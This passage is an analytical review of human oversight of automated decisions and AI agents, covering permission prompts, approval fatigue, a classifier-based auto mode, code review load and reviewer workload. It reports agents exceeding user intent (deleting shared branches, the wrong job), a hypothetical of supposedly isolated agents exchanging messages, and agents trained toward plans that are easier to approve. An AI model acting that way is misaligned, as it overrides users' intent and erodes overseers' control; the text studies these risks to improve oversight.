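A more modest approach is to keep the existing advice and add a second program that questions the user's decision. Pim Haselager, Cornelissen and their colleagues call this program a reflection machine. It makes no recommendations of its own. If a doctor is about to send a patient home, it might ask which symptom would change her mind, or point out a test result that fits her decision poorly.

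Cognitive forcing also makes people pause, but a 30-second delay is the same for every case, while a reflection machine's question can address the weakest part of a particular decision. Unlike the loop that Jonker and colleagues propose, a reflection machine deals with one decision at a time and does not help people revise the rules behind it. An overworked doctor could answer a single question more easily than hold a conversation about fairness, but she could also learn to click the question away.

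In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) compiled questions for such a program, starting with clinical decisions. They drew on Socratic questioning, in which a teacher tests a student's reasons by asking about them, and on a list of questions people ask about AI systems. They discussed the result briefly with two medical and three educational researchers. Such discussions can show whether the questions seem relevant, but not whether doctors who answer them make better decisions.

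A working prototype exists, and people who tried a version of the idea in a simulated police search generally liked it. Their approval is weak evidence of a benefit, since people in the meal experiment tended to do best with the designs they liked least. A proper test would use cases with known answers and compare the questions with both a plain delay and no interruption.

### Is the reflection still independent?

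Under any of these proposals, if the machine decides when a person should reflect and what about, she may think carefully about what it selects and never see the rest, including problems it fails to detect. In the triage experiment, for example, the scoring rule referred only ties to a person and settled every other case itself, including cases that many people would find troubling.

Being prompted does not by itself make reflection less independent. When a colleague asks a doctor "Have you considered his age?", the question influences what she thinks about, but her answer is still her own. However, colleagues have different blind spots, and she can talk to several of them. If a single program prompts every doctor in a hospital, any question it leaves out will be left out for all of them.

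Jonker and colleagues reply in part that the person may also start the process. This helps only if she has some other way to learn that something is wrong, because in the coactive arrangement she was doing other work so that she would not have to watch.

Limiting a machine's autonomy in allocating moral decisions may help. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* describes an experiment in which 72 people fought simulated fires with a machine that allocated moral decisions either to itself or to them. Moral trust, agreement with the allocations and meaningful human control were all higher when the machine was less autonomous. However, people may agree with a machine's allocations even if it failed to detect some moral questions.

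If the machine refers some decisions to people at random, they can find moral questions that it misses. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions raise a serious moral question and the machine flags 40 of them. If people also review a random 5 percent of all decisions, they have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten missed cases. Over 10,000 decisions with the same rates, the chance is over 99 percent. Random referral works slowly, but it doesn't depend on how the machine identifies moral questions.

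A reviewer who sees a case may still miss the problem. Only about one in 96 of the decisions that the machine did not flag would raise a serious question, and people are bad at finding rare targets. A case may also look acceptable on its own. A reviewer who saw only the 70-year-old man on the ward could easily assume that intensive care was full.

The best reply to the objection is to have people review groups of past cases, away from live operation, using criteria they choose themselves. A reviewer could take all the severely ill patients from the past month and compare where the older and younger ones were sent. She would have time to think, the problem would no longer be rare among the cases she reviewed, and she would have chosen the question herself instead of taking it from the machine. If she found that age was outweighing illness, she could change the rule for all later patients.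 The review would come too late for patients already affected, so a hospital would still need someone who can stop an obviously wrong decision when it is made.

Even this review depends on what the machine records. If the records list a nurse's profession but not where she was infected, comparing past cases will not reveal that the hospital ignored her stronger claim to a bed. The reviewers would have to talk to patients, families and the staff who treated them to learn this.

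## Approving the actions of AI agents

Unlike the machine in the triage experiments, which made one kind of decision about one patient at a time, an AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal and carries them out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface. Most of the evidence about supervising agents therefore comes from programmers.

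Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The agent reads some files, changes two of them, installs a missing component, runs the tests and tries again when one fails. The programmer can supervise it by answering a permission prompt before each action that could do harm. Or she can let the agent work, watch what it does and interrupt if something looks wrong. Her job is then much like that of a driver using partial automation, because she may get no signal when the agent makes a mistake.

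Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also supervise agents before and after the work, by setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent and reviewing the finished result.

### What each approval requires

A command can look the same whether it is safe or harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. To judge that deletion, the user would have to remember the goal, which may have been to tidy only her own computer. She would also need to know the agent's plan, how it had picked the branches a few steps earlier, and whether colleagues would lose work that nobody could restore. In another case, a user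 said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, using a command that would have looked just as ordinary if it had named the right job.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give a similar list of what an approver has to keep in mind and argue that current interfaces do little to help. They add that the approver is usually also the user. The programmer, for example, wants her checkout page repaired, and each action she refuses delays the repair.

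### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier article from the company put the figure at 93 percent. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

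As people gain experience with AI agents, they more often let them work without approval. New users let the agent do everything without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for people who have had around ten sessions.

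Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. But not every interruption means the user has caught an error. In about a third of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to carry on alone. The comparison may also be skewed, because people who never came to trust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

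An AI agent's turns are easy to watch when they are short, and half of them last less than about 45 seconds. But in January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. Bainbridge thought people could keep their attention on a quiet display for only half an hour.

### Fatigue or well-placed trust

An approval rate of 97 percent could come from a careful user or a careless one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands should be refused. A user who refuses those 10 and 20 harmless ones approves 97 percent. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97 percent, but stops an average of only 0.3 of the 10 that should be refused.

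Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and notes that they reject 39 percent of the plans an agent proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The difference shows that people do reject some of what they are asked to approve, but it isn't strong evidence of fatigue. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another design, while she has no reason to reject a request to run a routine test.

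As with fraud alerts, better evidence would be whether people slow down when the agent proposes something unfamiliar or destructive. A tired user would not slow down, and would approve more requests as the day went on even though the agent had become no safer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approvals stay constant, and whether people take longer over more complex operations. They warn that an employer could misuse such records to judge staff. The most direct test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it.

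In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

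Well-placed trust can't explain why testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have clicked fastest from the start. But fatigue explains only a small part of the result, because around 83 percent of testers approved the command early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. They may not have read or understood it, or they may have had too little at stake to care, since the code wasn't theirs and they couldn't lose anything they valued. Developers working on their own company's database might do much better.

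The published results also leave out how often testers refused harmless commands, so they don't show whether testers could tell harmful commands from harmless ones but were reluctant to refuse. Anthropic used the test to support a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be welcome.

### Finished work that looks right

Many users judge an agent by its finished work instead of its separate steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The code was correct in some tasks, and in others it contained either a defect that made the automatic checks fail or a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart activity, and asked how confident they were.

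Participants easily spotted faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects, where no check failed, and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the problem, and some saw such evidence and misread it. Lack of effort therefore doesn't always explain their difficulty, since a person who runs several tests is engaged even if none of the tests could have exposed the defect.

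This is a problem because developers sometimes treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, as Dhanorkar observed. That shortcut works for the defects that tests detect, but developers would have noticed those anyway.

In interviews with 12 other people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that some knew when they had stopped checking, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards. One person started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. An error can prompt people to resume checking only if they notice it.

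People also miss errors when the agent's work needs no programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. The employees ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 collections of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 answers about whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money.

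In the failed pizza order, the participant had asked for extra items. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. A quick look at the basket would have revealed the error. The study was small and the errors were minor. However, the participants knew about agents and were fully able to correct this one, so the results suggest that permission to intervene is of little use to people who have not noticed a problem.

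### Code review when AI writes the code

In a software company, a second supervisor usually checks the work. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

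The number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The number of developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. The table converts these rates into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the announcement.

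| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

So people were commenting on more code than before, but nine times as many changes went through without anyone looking at them. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. This looks more like a fixed capacity for careful review than a loss of interest. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers probably didn't have time to read twice as many changes, which were also larger, with the same care.

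The company's results did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This suggests that either the automated reviewers caught about as many serious faults as human reviewers had, or human reviewers had caught few of the faults that lead developers to reverse a change.

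He and colleagues rightly treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Merge rates are a poor measure of quality once the standard for merging has changed, and developers reverse a change only if they notice that it is bad. Code that works today but that nobody understands would not show up in either figure. The study also covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and it can't separate the effect of AI on review from the effects of other changes there.

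Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. For developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these developers' work in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the fall from half to under 30 percent is a better estimate of what changed than the gap between 30 and 80 percent.

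Reviewers have responded to the volume by using AI themselves. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Those who reported using it still had difficulty with the volume. Interviews suggested that a growing queue leads people to adopt AI for review.

### Twelve hundred agents at once

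A large enough group of agents will take more actions than people can approve individually. Suppose a company tests 1,200 agents at once, intending to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchange 70,000 messages and files.

A person who spent 30 seconds on each message or file would need 583 hours to get through them, or about 73 eight-hour days.

The agents are not supposed to communicate, so a single message between them is a reason to stop the test. A simple automatic alarm could report that message, so supervisors also should not aim to read everything.

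### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight depends on, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a stronger claim than that people cannot keep up. The argument has five main premises, and the kind of evidence differs between them.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Supervisors have several jobs at once and more information than they can follow | Developers' accounts of working with agents, and the way agents work |
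| People under load take shortcuts and accept what a machine suggests | Mostly experiments with older automation and decision aids |
| Long use of AI weakens skill and critical thinking | Studies of other AI tools, and self-reports |
| People with weaker skills and less awareness supervise worse | Older automation research, and developers' accounts of agents |
| Agents trained on hasty approvals become easier to approve | Reasoning, with some support from studies of chatbots |

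Newer experiments strengthen the first two premises. The testers who approved dangerous commands and the programmers who missed silent defects were supervising agents, or believed they were. These studies show that supervision is poor, but because each observed people for only a short time, they don't show that supervising made people worse at it.

The premise about skill is the most important but has the weakest support. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced activity is expected during an easier task and does not show that the participants had become worse at writing. Self-reports are more relevant, though people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. Dissanayake and colleagues quote a student who generated everything with AI and said their coding skills were "getting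 rusty."

A direct test would measure how well developers find faults in code without help, before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept writing code by hand. Mitchell and colleagues call for more empirical research on this kind of decline. Their conclusion is a reasonable prediction from Bainbridge's argument about unused skills, but without such a test it is not an established fact about agents.

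The slogan also conflates writing code with supervising it. Programmers who delegate the writing lose practice at it, but supervising could give them another kind of practice if they read the code closely and worked out where it might fail. On that view, the danger comes from combining delegation with light checking. Much of the evidence above involves that combination, but oversight can avoid it.

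The last premise describes a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it produces more plans of that kind, which the next tired supervisor will find even easier to approve. The loop requires no bad intentions, only that a company treat approval as a sign of good work. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

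They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to assess, while an agent takes actions that someone has to approve, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users gives the objection some support, which would be stronger if Anthropic knew that these users interrupted at the right moments.

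### Fewer approvals, in better places

If people approve nearly everything, asking them less often might remove little protection. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a second AI model checks actions that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approvals.

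In the test with 1,053 people, this check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they stopped only 6 of those it let through. An earlier version did less well on real cases, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. It also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic warns that the check is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

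A filter of this kind also raises the share of dangerous actions among those a person reviews. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A person asked to approve every action would see one dangerous action per 1,000 prompts. At the earlier version's rates, the filter would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If she reviewed only those 48, about one in six would be dangerous, and people find common targets much more easily than rare ones. She might still approve some of the dangerous ones, so it is safer to block first and ask her only when the agent has no other way to proceed. In either case, she would not see the two dangerous actions that the filter missed.

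The filter's mistakes suggest that the user's judgement would be most useful on questions about what she intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. Only the user knows what she meant by "clean up", but she may be less able than the model to identify what an obscure command does.

People can also choose for themselves when to check an agent's work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to, but goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams. This is one satisfied customer's account on a company's website, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it works.

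### Summaries that save time but not errors

Another remedy is to give the supervisor less to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tried three kinds of summary with 12 people who had to decide whether an agent's answer was correct. Participants detected the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. They did best with a summary of what the task required, which they also liked most. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still execute a step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution.

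The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. They found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster. Their accuracy improved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with so few participants. When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher than before.

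Saving time helps a reviewer with a long queue, as long as she uses it to check something else. But an organisation that judged the interface by reviewers' speed and confidence would greatly overestimate how much it had improved oversight. Explanations of a risk score had a similar effect on the fraud analysts.

### Rotation, practice and workload

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. They do not report a trial of these with agents, though breaks restored performance in the monitoring experiments. Anthropic's test suggests that if a break returned a tired approver fully to her starting level, she would catch about 17 percent of dangerous commands instead of 5 percent, and would still approve most of them.

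They also want supervisors to do their underlying task regularly without AI. This follows from research on skills that people stop using, but nobody has established how much practice a developer would need. A company would also have to give up some output. In He and colleagues' study, developers gained more from AI as they used it more, so managers with a target to meet would be tempted to cancel the practice first. And writing code by hand may not be the best preparation for finding faults in code that looks finished. Reviewing changes with planted defects, and then learning which ones they missed, would give supervisors practice at reviewing and measure how well they do it.

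A system could also send people less work when they are busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarine crews who review an AI system's reasoning about cybersecurity alerts. Their system would estimate how busy the operator is from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three changes of course, speed or depth within an hour, would count as high load, and the system would then hold back minor alerts. It would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to an attack, and pass on more alerts when the submarine's communications are active.

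Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that such data predict how well people review, a hypothesis rather than a result. They also recognise that operators who see only the cases the system selects may begin to approve them automatically. In their design, the system therefore records everything it handles alone and sometimes makes the operator review cases it would otherwise have handled.

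A software company already knows how many pull requests are waiting for each reviewer, so it could try a simpler version and send each new one to whoever has the shortest queue. That would not help once everyone's queue was too long. The company would then have to hire more reviewers, decide openly which changes need no human review, or slow the agents down.
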